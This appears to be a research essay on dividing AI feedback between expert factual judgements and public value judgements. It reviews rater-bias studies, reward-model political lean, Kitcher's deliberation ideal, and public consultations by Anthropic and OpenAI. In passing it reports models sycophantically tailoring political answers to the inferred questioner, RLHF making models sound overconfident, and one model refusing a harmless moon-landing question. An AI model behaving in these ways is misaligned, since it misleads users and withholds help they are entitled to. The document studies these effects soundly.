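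People's values also influence their factual answers more when they don't know the facts. *A Measurement Gap?* (2025) found that partisan gaps in American knowledge surveys were roughly 40 per cent smaller when the questions lacked certain features that inflate those gaps. Its explanation is that people who don't know the answer guess whatever suits their party. Experts have less need to guess, but lay raters may need explicit permission to say they don't know, which a form that requires a choice between two answers doesn't give.

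### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters of AI answers can be misled by things unrelated to their values. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* with crowdworkers who were native English speakers and had perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs. One group marked whether each answer had each of ten possible errors, such as being factually incorrect, going off topic or refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5.

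Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on overall scores would have discouraged them only weakly. This supports asking raters about facts separately.

But the separate answers also mixed different judgments together. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written to a different request. Such a response is off topic but no more likely to contain false statements, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked these responses as factually wrong more often than on-topic ones. They seem to have decided that the response was bad overall and then rated every aspect of it as bad.

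In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write some answers in a cautious, uncertain tone and others in an authoritative one. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and more when the tone was authoritative. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Complicated language did not have this effect on factual ratings.

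Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, which came from a different group of people. Some of this correlation may be justified, since correct answers warrant a confident tone. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other tested models with the same quality score. The models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound confident.

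The researchers were not neutral about their own hypothesis, and they say their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The models are also long out of date, but the result is about how people read, and there is no obvious reason they would read differently now. The result matters a lot for dividing oversight between experts and the public, because the design already asked about facts separately and had a separate group answer. The bias remained because both groups were lay people, and probably because they judged claims by how they sounded instead of looking them up.

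Later work has found similar problems in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that lists, links, bold text and emojis sway their scores. The researchers adjusted the parts of a reward model that respond to these features and used the corrected model to produce training data. In three of four settings, language models trained on this data were more truthful on a test designed to elicit common false beliefs. This shows that a developer can remove some of the bias after collecting ratings, without finding new raters.

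Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that raters' approval is the wrong measure of accuracy, since people without expertise use fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality. They propose testing models with forecasting scores and calibration benchmarks, which check whether claims made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. This works for predicting relapse within six months, because someone can eventually count the relapses. It helps less when a developer needs a judgement today on a question that no benchmark covers.

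### Political lean in reward models trained on facts

A developer might remove human opinion from factual training as far as possible and still get a model with political preferences. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only on true and false statements. They used four datasets: claims about people and things drawn from Wikipedia, school-style science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that other AI models wrote. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, giving 12 combinations.

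They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. Three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

The training data contained little political content that could explain the lean. The researchers found some in about 2 per cent of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1 per cent of the others, and they removed it before training. They also considered whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", for instance, a reward model might penalise the word. To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words.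 It showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, the AI-written facts, so style may explain the lean there.

Another explanation is that the left-leaning statements contained more truth. Many of the pairs probably mix facts with values, and a model trained on facts should prefer the more accurate statement, whichever side it favours. This explanation would fit best with a large left lean on climate change, but in the researchers' regression for these models, the lean was smaller there than on labour unions, LGBTQ rights or immigration. On the death penalty and taxes, the models preferred the right-leaning statement. Truth may explain some of the result, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

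Fulay and colleagues suggest that models may learn about politics from the text they process before this training. For example, a model might have learned that certain positions tend to appear in the same sort of writing as scientific facts. When researchers then reward facts, they may also reward whatever else sounds like that writing. Nobody has shown that this happens. The political statements are another source of doubt, because an AI model wrote them and may have made one side sound better than the other.

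Studies of chatbots' own answers point in several directions:

- *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that models with no training beyond predicting text were close to neutral, and that training them to follow instructions moved them left. Size made little difference among the open models it tested.
- Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found the strongest lean in the larger models.
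- *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the lean follows from the aims of the training, since avoiding harm and including everyone are closer to progressive than to conservative priorities.
- *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in all six models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their answers moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican, eight times as far as they moved to the left for a progressive Democrat.

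The last paper's explanation is that chatbots, by default, answer as if the questioner leans left and tailor their answers to please that person. This may well explain part of the lean in chatbots, but it cannot easily explain the earlier result, because Fulay and colleagues' reward models scored bare statements, with no questioner to please. Attributing the lean to the aims of training has a similar problem, since nobody had trained those reward models to avoid harm or to be inclusive. I don't think any of these explanations is established. Even so, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) cites the finding that truthfulness training produces a left lean as a reason for developers to correct models afterwards.

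For dividing oversight between experts and the public, where the lean appeared matters more than its cause. Suppose a developer trains one reward model on experts' factual ratings and another on the public's values, then adds the two scores. If the factual model also gives higher scores to one side's opinions, it will shift the total on questions left to the public, even though no expert gave an opinion on them. A developer can test for this by having the factual model score pairs of opposed opinions that no fact could settle, such as "Liberty matters more than equality" and its reverse. The two should get about the same score. If they don't, the developer could use the factual model only on sentences that make checkable claims.

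### Crowds compared with fact-checkers

Lay raters make many mistakes, but in 2021 Jennifer Allen and colleagues found that experts don't always need to replace them on factual questions. They took 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated accuracy after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The researchers averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. These averages agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

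That standard is not very demanding, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. But the lay people had done no research and cost much less. In a less encouraging study from the same year, William Godel and colleagues had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers assess 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, before the public could have seen much fact-checking by others. No way of combining the lay ratings matched the professionals. The crowds did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics, but excluding everyone else loses some of the appeal of asking the public.

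A balanced crowd works by cancelling errors that run in opposite directions. In an invented example, 30 of 100 women will relapse, raters on one side of politics guess 20 on average, and raters on the other side guess 40. Equal numbers of each will average 30, the correct number. If a confidently worded answer lowers everyone's guess by 10, the average falls to 20, and adding more raters will not correct it. Political balance can therefore help with the partisan errors that Mettler and Mondak describe, but not with the assertiveness effect that Hosking and colleagues found, unless people differ in how they respond to a confident tone.

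Crowds seem to be poor judges of medical answers. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Shekar and colleagues gave 300 people without medical expertise a mix of answers from doctors and from an AI model. Physicians had already sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate. The participants rated even the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. A larger crowd would probably not have helped, since the participants mostly made the same mistake.

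The choice between a crowd and experts therefore depends on the question. A crowd may be good enough to judge whether a news headline is plausible, because most people know something relevant and their biases differ. It is a poor judge of a drug interaction, and a developer can find this out inexpensively by having experts check a sample of the crowd's answers. The crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers might have caught more of them with a reliable source and ten minutes for each claim, but paying them for that time may cost more than hiring an expert.

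### What separate questions and separate groups can repair

Asking raters separate questions mainly preserves information that an overall score loses. A developer can see that an answer was popular but wrong, which a score based mostly on refusals and tone would hide. Separate questions do little to correct for a rater whose dislike of an answer affects all her judgments of it.

Giving factual and value questions to different people removes one way that values can influence factual judgments. In Barron and colleagues' experiment, value questions seem to have reminded participants what they would like the facts to be. Doctors who never see the value questions won't get that reminder, and the public's preferences can't affect the doctors' estimates. But doctors still have their own values, and splitting the questions between two groups of lay people doesn't make them better at noticing false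 claims.

| Source of error | Separate questions | Separate groups | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall score gives little weight to factual errors | Repair most of it | Add little | Reporting the factual score on its own |
| Dislike of an answer lowers its factual rating | Help a little | Help if the factual raters don't see the whole answer | Showing raters single claims |
| Values shape predictions | Can make it worse if the value question comes first | Help, but experts have values too | Asking for the prediction first; comparing it with results |
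| Confident wording hides errors | Do not repair it | Help only if the factual group can check claims | Rewriting claims in a neutral tone |
| A reward model trained on facts prefers one side's opinions | Do not repair it | Do not repair it | Testing the model on opposed opinions |

Several of the remedies in the last column would take little work. A developer could take the supportive answer, extract the claim that relapse is unlikely, rewrite it in plain words, and send only that to the psychiatrists, who would not know whether the answer was warm or cold, or whether it took the woman's side. But a claim can be accurate on its own and misleading in context, so somebody would still have to read the whole answer.

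None of these experiments compared all the arrangements directly. Researchers could have lay people and doctors rate the same answers, with some of each group answering one overall question and the rest answering separate questions about facts and values. They could plant known errors in some of the answers and vary the tone. The results would show how much of the improvement comes from separating the questions and how much from using doctors, which a developer needs to know before paying for them.

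## What the public supplies: values stated after learning the facts

Besides the experts' predictions, a developer needs the public's answers to questions such as how much extra risk of relapse is worth accepting to avoid a small risk to the child. These answers depend partly on what people believe about the facts, so a quick survey could collect answers based on mistaken beliefs. A man who says that no risk to a child is ever worth taking may imagine a relapse as a few bad weeks. If he learns that some women who relapse stop eating or attempt suicide, he may answer differently, even though he cares about mothers and children as much as before.

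A developer that tells people the facts before asking about their values has to decide how much they should learn, who should teach them, and whether they should hear from each other. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has worked out in detail what an informed public choice would involve, though he was writing about what scientists should research.

### Well-ordered science, step by step

Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) rejects two simple ways of setting priorities for research. Under what he calls "vulgar democracy", research follows the preferences of citizens, whatever they are. Under elitism, it follows the preferences of those who supposedly know best, either scientists or the people who pay them. Kitcher thinks uninformed voters would overlook what research could achieve and what their choices would do to other people, while elites tend to neglect people with less money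 and influence.

He calls science "well-ordered" when scientists pursue the research that a group of ideal deliberators would choose. Dale Jamieson sets out the procedure in *Science's Social Responsibility*, his review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. The right-hand column below applies it to the antidepressant case.

| Step | Kitcher's procedure | The antidepressant case |
|---|---|---|
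| Representation | Deliberators with different starting preferences speak for all parts of society | A sample of citizens, including women who have been depressed in pregnancy |
| Tutoring | Scientists explain what research could achieve and why people came to care about it | Doctors explain what a relapse is like and what the drug might do to the child |
| Mutual engagement | Deliberators explain what they want, hear what others need, and revise their preferences | A woman who relapsed and the parent of a sick child each describe what happened |
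| Weighing outcomes | They say which results they want and how much | They say how many extra relapses they would accept to spare one child |
| Expert estimates | Impartial experts estimate the chance that each line of research will deliver those results | Psychiatrists and obstetricians estimate what each answer would lead to |
| Final choice | An arbitrator draws up possible research programmes and the deliberators vote | The developer drafts several policies for the chatbot and the citizens choose one |

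By the fourth step, the deliberators have what Kitcher calls tutored preferences, which are what people want after learning the relevant facts and each other's needs. For example, someone who wants more research on baldness might change his mind after hearing that scientists are close to a vaccine for a fatal childhood disease, or after meeting a parent whose child died of it. In the 2001 version, nobody has to sacrifice their own wishes to other people's.

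This resembles the split between experts and the public, since citizens choose the goals and experts estimate how to reach them. But Kitcher's deliberators learn the facts before they state their values, and they make the final choice themselves. They therefore reach an overall verdict, as Dewey's public does.

The conversation is hypothetical. Kitcher thought that holding it across a whole population would probably be a very bad idea, because real people deliberate imperfectly and the process would take a lot of resources. He wanted institutions that would reach roughly the same decisions by other means.

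### From 2001 to 2011

Kitcher's *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) responded to a different problem, public distrust of science. Many Americans rejected evolution, and people in several countries doubted what scientists told them about climate change or genetically modified food. Kitcher hoped that bringing the public's values into science would restore trust. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, describe how he extended the ideal conversation to cover who may submit findings, when a finding counts as public knowledge, and how people get access to that knowledge and use it. The public's values thus help determine how much evidence is enough, which is hard to fit into a split between facts and values, a problem discussed in the next section.

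Kitcher also made the conversation much larger, with deliberators who speak for everyone in the world, including people not yet born. He now expects them to be more generous too, and to dedicate themselves to promoting the wishes that the others eventually form.

Brown describes another change in a review that shares the book's title, *Science in a Democratic Society*. In the earlier version, scientists could judge which questions were significant by looking at practical uses and natural curiosity, and moral and political values came in later. By 2011, Kitcher holds that a problem is significant because the ideal conversation would pick it out. He applies a similar test to ethics in general. Under this test, people should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if all humans, present and future, would endorse it in a conversation where they engaged fully with each other and aimed to give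 everyone an equal chance of a worthwhile life.

Voting became less important. Durán and Pirtle (2020) note in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* that the deliberators of 2011 look first for what is best for everyone, then for something everyone can accept, and vote only if they find neither. In the antidepressant case, people who disagree about the risks might all accept a chatbot that gives the woman the estimates and lets her weigh them. That would be a real agreement, but she would still have to make the hardest value judgement herself.

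### Can anyone know what ideal deliberators would choose?

Several critics complained that such an idealised conversation could not guide real decisions. Kitcher replied that they had confused an aim with the means of reaching it. In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues that this reply fails because nobody can find out what the aim is. He compares Kitcher with John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls made his question easier by removing most differences between the choosers and giving them a short list of options, yet philosophers still dispute his answer. Kitcher's question is harder, because his deliberators bring every human perspective with them and have to decide how much support each possible research project deserves.

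Kitcher does predict one of the deliberators' conclusions, that medical research should follow a "fair-share principle". Each disease would get research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how hard it is to treat. Medical researchers now spend a disproportionate share of their effort on treatments that mostly benefit well-off patients.

Larroulet Philippi replies that Kitcher's deliberators might just as well choose a principle other than fair shares. Suppose one disease causes 80 per cent of the suffering in a population and another causes 20 per cent. The fair-share principle would divide the money 80 to 20. Deliberators who thought that every patient has an equal claim to an effort on their behalf might divide it equally. If the second disease mainly affected the poorest people, they might give it most of the money, and if it were much easier to cure, they might do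 the same for the sake of efficiency. Kitcher's description of the conversation doesn't settle which principle they would choose. Larroulet Philippi thinks a panel of real citizens couldn't settle it either, because no panel can represent the unborn or make its members devote themselves to each other's wishes.

Irzık and Kurtulmus accept that such criticism has force, but point out that most critics have ignored Kitcher's practical proposals of 2011, which involve real citizens. A developer can likewise treat the conversation as a model for a procedure it actually carries out. Larroulet Philippi's own argument allows for this, since he distinguishes ideals that consist of an answer from ideals that consist of a procedure, such as free and fair elections. If the developer convenes a panel, anyone can find out what the panel decided, but the developer can no longer claim that ideal deliberators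 would have decided the same thing.

### Why should an imaginary conversation count?

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no reason to adopt the ideal. He examines the traditional arguments for democracy and Kitcher's own reasons, and concludes that none of them supports it. Arguments for democracy might not carry over to an imaginary conversation. One of them is that voting treats people as equals by giving each of them a say, which an imaginary conversation does not do.

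Kitcher argues in his defence that without some idea of where we want to go, attempts to improve things are "leaps in the dark". Larroulet Philippi answers, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, that we can tell that less discrimination against women makes a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like. Similarly, a developer doesn't need a theory of ideal deliberation to see that people should know the risk of relapse before they say how much risk is acceptable. This gives tutoring a more modest justification, that it corrects mistakes people would want corrected.

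Jamieson has a related doubt. He suspects that Kitcher confuses two reasons a decision may be acceptable, its content and the fairness of the process that produced it. Kitcher suggests that well-ordered science would not make the worst-off people worse off. Jamieson imagines a research policy that brings enormous benefits to almost everyone but leaves the worst-off slightly poorer, and he sees nothing to stop the ideal deliberators from choosing it. A developer that consults the public faces the same difficulty. If it accepts the public's answer only when it likes it, the process adds little to the developer's own judgement.

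### Does the ideal allow elite rule?

Kitcher judges decisions by whether they match what ideal deliberators would want, so a small group could meet his standard by guessing correctly, without consulting anybody. Brown objects that Kitcher seems happy for an elite to decide this way, and says Dewey would have preferred real participation even if its results were further from the ideal. Brown finds Kitcher's attitude to actual public involvement unclear, though he does not accuse him of contradicting himself. Kitcher's best reply is that the same book recommends citizens' panels and juries.

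The objection matters more for AI than it did for research policy, because predicting the public's views has become so easy. A company could ask a language model what well-informed citizens would say about antidepressants in pregnancy and base its rules on the answer. The rules would meet Kitcher's standard if the prediction were right, but nobody could tell if it were wrong, because the company would never have asked the people whose values it claimed to follow.

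### The tutor's influence

Of the practical methods, Kitcher most favours a version of deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. As Irzık and Kurtulmus describe it, scientists first explain to a representative group of citizens what the scientific community agrees on and why. The group then hears challenges to that consensus, and the scientists respond. The citizens keep asking questions until they have no doubts left. They then report a unanimous verdict in favour of the consensus and explain to everyone else what convinced them.

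This plan is meant for questions of fact, and Irzık and Kurtulmus write that even there such one-way teaching "smacks of indoctrination". It would be more troubling for questions of value, where no expert consensus has the same claim to be right. A developer should be suspicious if citizens started out divided on how far a chatbot should defer to a pregnant woman and all agreed with the tutor by Sunday evening.

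Tutors can influence people's values without telling them anything false. Suppose a drug raises the chance of some problem in the child from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. A tutor could truthfully say that the drug doubles the risk or that 98 children in 100 are unaffected. The tutor could also invite either a woman who nearly died during a relapse or the parents of a child with the problem to speak. Citizens would probably weigh the risks differently if they heard only one of the two descriptions, or only one of the two speakers.

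Irzık and Kurtulmus suggest choosing tutors with no conflict of interest and telling citizens about their records and credentials. A few days of teaching may not prepare people to check the evidence on a subject like climate change, but they can learn to judge whether a researcher is competent and honest. The experts should also listen, respond to criticism and sometimes learn from lay people who know more about a particular matter. By these standards, an AI company should not be the only tutor on its own products.

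A developer can also test whether the doctor who writes the briefing influences citizens' answers. It could randomly assign citizens to two groups and have doctors with different views write each group's briefing. If both groups accept about the same number of relapses to spare one child, the doctors' views probably had little influence. If the groups differ widely, their answers partly reflect the doctors' views.

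### How much do citizens need to know?

Kitcher gives no clear test of when people have learned enough. Durán and Pirtle propose one for organisations that consult ordinary citizens about technical projects. Citizens should learn how the question came to matter and which values lie behind it, and they should feel able to give a view. They do not have to pass an exam in the science. In the antidepressant case, they would need to know why doctors worry about both relapse and the effects of drugs in pregnancy, but not how the drug acts on the brain.

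Durán and Pirtle explored this standard using forums that NASA supported in Arizona and Boston in 2014. Pirtle had worked on the forums for NASA. The organisers recruited 183 people who roughly matched each state's population, sent them background material and seated them in groups of six to eight with a facilitator. In the last session, the groups spent about an hour discussing three plans for Mars: keeping the crew in orbit while robots explored the surface, sending people down for a short visit, or founding a permanent settlement.

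The researchers then went through transcripts from several tables and classified each debate by what the participants were unsure about. Of the 45 debates they list, 15 were about values, 18 about facts and 12 about both. Only four ended in a decision. One table quickly agreed that astronauts may risk their lives if they understand the danger, which is a value judgement that needs little technical knowledge. The same table had not been told the cost of the mission when it discussed how to pay for it, and one woman assumed the figure was so high that NASA was ashamed to reveal it.

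Durán and Pirtle stress how much of the discussion was about values, and they wanted the background material to include more of the history of Mars exploration. But facts were at issue in 30 of the 45 debates, so teaching people only why a question matters would be risky. Whether people feel ready is also a weak test, because in Liu and Ditto's research, those who thought they were well informed showed a stronger link between their moral views and their beliefs about consequences. A developer could add a short quiz on the few facts most relevant to the choice, and use the results to decide what to explain again rather than whom to exclude.

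### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used the public's views to train a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had given confusing answers in a pilot.

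Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about a topic. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that changing the AI's principles could not meet, such as having it report crimes. This left 275 statements.

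An algorithm sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with it, then multiplied the two probabilities to get a score. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One with 99 per cent and 50 per cent would score only about 0.50, even if the first group were much larger. This prevents a large group from imposing its principles on a small one. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own principles at the time. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.

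The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the public's list also appeared in the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, balance and access for people with disabilities than the company did. The public also more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

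Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which list they used:

- **Ability.** The models did almost equally well on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public's model and 72.4 for the company's) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2).
- **Social bias.** On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.
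- **Political opinions.** The public's model matched the views of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points, probably because it declined to give opinions more often.
- **Human ratings.** People found the two about equally helpful. There was a small difference in ratings of harm, but the paper calls this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

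The models also differed in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists agree it was real, while the company's model refused to answer.

The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. Most of those principles express values, but nobody briefed participants on the principles' likely effects, and participants did not discuss them with each other. Someone who votes for free speech even when content may do harm is partly guessing how much harm it would do. Huang and colleagues suggest that examples of a model's behaviour would have helped people connect abstract principles with results, and that discussion might have produced more considered views.

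They also left conflicts between principles to the model. In the antidepressant case, most people would probably agree that a chatbot should respect a patient's choices and also that it should protect her health. A list with both principles doesn't determine which answer she should get. The scoring method makes such unresolved conflicts more likely, because it favours statements that nearly everyone accepts and drops those that divide the two groups. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation even before this selection and hope that public input can bridge political divides. But people often agree on general statements and disagree once they have to give something up.

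### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI had earlier described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as models' behaviour. In the consultation it published in August 2025, each participant looked at between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80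 per cent of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec, so the 80 per cent is an imperfect measure of whether people agree with the rules.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI vendor, the company clarified that its models may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, about any topic or politician, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to particular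 audiences, but the company rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but the company postponed this until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of these decisions.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* still barred erotica in most contexts. It allowed models to criticise pseudoscientific practices such as conversion therapy, and instructed them to respond supportively to indirect hints of suicide as well as explicit mentions. A researcher had inferred from the participants' comments that they would want models to notice such hints. The match does not prove that the consultation led to the wording, since OpenAI was also revising its policies for other reasons.

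Participants in this exercise gave overall verdicts, so someone who ranked a tailored political message highly may value free expression or may doubt that such messages change many votes. OpenAI's staff rejected the proposal partly because they expected it to allow large-scale manipulation, a risk that participants judging one conversation at a time had little reason to consider. The company could have explained the risk and asked the same people again. If they had still wanted tailored messages, OpenAI would have learned that they disagreed with its values as well as its predictions. OpenAI says that participants did not weigh trade-offs, such as erotica against children's safety, and that better methods would give people more context and time. Konya and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their mental-health trial by having the public vote on objectives.

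The public's role has remained advisory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions many changes made in response to public feedback, but staff from across the company approve the final text. The company also writes that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make on ethical questions. That is a good reason to ask people about trade-offs directly, but neither this consultation nor Anthropic's experiment did so.

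### A deliberative poll on chatbots

In Fishkin's version of deliberative polling, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing that presents competing arguments, discusses the subject in small groups and puts questions to experts. The participants then answer the same questions again in private, and the group does not have to agree. The organisers can therefore measure people's views before and after they learn about the subject.

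Opinions can change a great deal. In a 2019 poll of about 500 American voters that Fishkin helped run, the share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third.

Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method to discuss generative AI in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, most participants accepted chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, and chatbots that behave in human-like ways, as long as users know about it.

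These people had more chance to learn than the participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises, but most of their answers were still judgments about policies. Whether a chatbot should seem human depends partly on a prediction about whether lonely users would come to rely on it too much. A participant who changed their mind on such a question may have learned something about the effects, come to care more about other users, or followed the slant of the briefing.

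A developer could distinguish some of these by asking about predictions and trade-offs separately, before and after the discussion. Suppose a woman first prefers the supportive answer to the question about antidepressants and later prefers the cautious one. If her estimate of the risk of relapse has risen but she would still accept the same number of relapses to spare one child, she has changed her mind about the facts. If her estimate is the same but she would now accept fewer relapses, her values have changed, and the developer should look at what the tutors told her.

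## What experts supply: factual verdicts and the value choices inside them

Under the split, the public weighs a relapse against a risk to the child, and experts estimate how likely each one is. A developer can ask experts whether a claim is true, such as "This drug is safe in pregnancy", or how likely a consequence is, such as a relapse within six months.

This division of oversight works best if experts usually agree and their remaining disagreements are about the evidence. Studies of clinicians who rate AI answers give reason to doubt both conditions. Some philosophers of science have also long argued that even experts who agree completely about the evidence must make a value judgement before they can answer yes or no.

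### Doctors' agreement in HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians also wrote the criteria for grading the answers.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians about whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. That is better than chance, but not by a wide margin, because the physicians said yes about 77 per cent of the time, and two people who said yes that often at random would disagree in about 35 per cent of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). HealthBench's developers reported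 somewhat lower agreement, from 55 to 75 per cent.

The developers thought that the disagreement had several causes. Some concern facts or wording, such as ambiguous conversations and differences in medical specialty. Others, such as physicians' tolerance of risk and their views of severity, are at least partly about values. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out which causes matter most. They had three AI models classify each criterion as factual, procedural or normative, meaning that it says what ought to happen. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative wording, but this explained only about 1 per cent of the variation. The models also classified the criteria inconsistently, with one calling 91 per cent of them normative and another 71 per cent. That should worry a developer who hopes to have a model decide which questions go to experts and which to the public.

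Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Where details were missing or the wording was ambiguous, physicians split in 28.0 per cent of cases. Where medicine itself had no settled answer, they split in 13.4 per cent, close to the 13.2 per cent for conversations with no uncertainty. One possible reason is that doctors can agree that an answer should admit what nobody knows, but may imagine different patients when the history is missing. A developer should therefore tell psychiatrists which drug the pregnant woman takes and how bad her past episodes were before asking them anything.

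Even so, these labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may be inconsistency within individual physicians, which could not be measured because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 per cent of the time.

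### Clinicians on distress and suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses and found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o. The reviewers agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

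"Desirable" is an overall verdict, so those figures don't show what the clinicians disagreed about. In one of the company's examples, a user likes talking to AI more than to real people, and the model encourages contact with others. A psychologist can predict whether such a user will become lonelier, but has no special authority on whether a person who is content with a chatbot ought to want human company instead, because that is a question of values.

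A smaller study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons more closely. After training together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists each scored all 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented messages about mental health, rating eight qualities from 1 to 5. Intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. By a common standard, anything under 0.40 is poor. Correctness, which meant conformity with clinical evidence and was the most factual of the eight, reached only 0.20. The psychiatrists disagreed more on suicide and self-harm than on attention-deficit disorder.

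The lowest result was for whether an answer made the chatbot's limits clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2, including nearly all of those that Expert A scored 4. In interviews, Expert C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

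Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but coherent views of good care, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. This fits the dispute over reminders well, since both psychiatrists could have agreed on whether an answer contained a reminder but differed over whether it should. But some other disagreements look factual. Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat and not try again. Researchers could test this prediction by counting how many people come back.

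The study also had only three psychiatrists, and intraclass correlations are low when the answers are all of similar quality, even if raters give similar scores. The paper describes its harm scales in two opposite ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether Expert C saw the most danger in the answers or the least. Ratings of a harm's severity and likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the psychiatrists hardly distinguished them. A developer who wants doctors to judge likelihood and the public to judge severity can't get a separate judgment of likelihood from scores like these.

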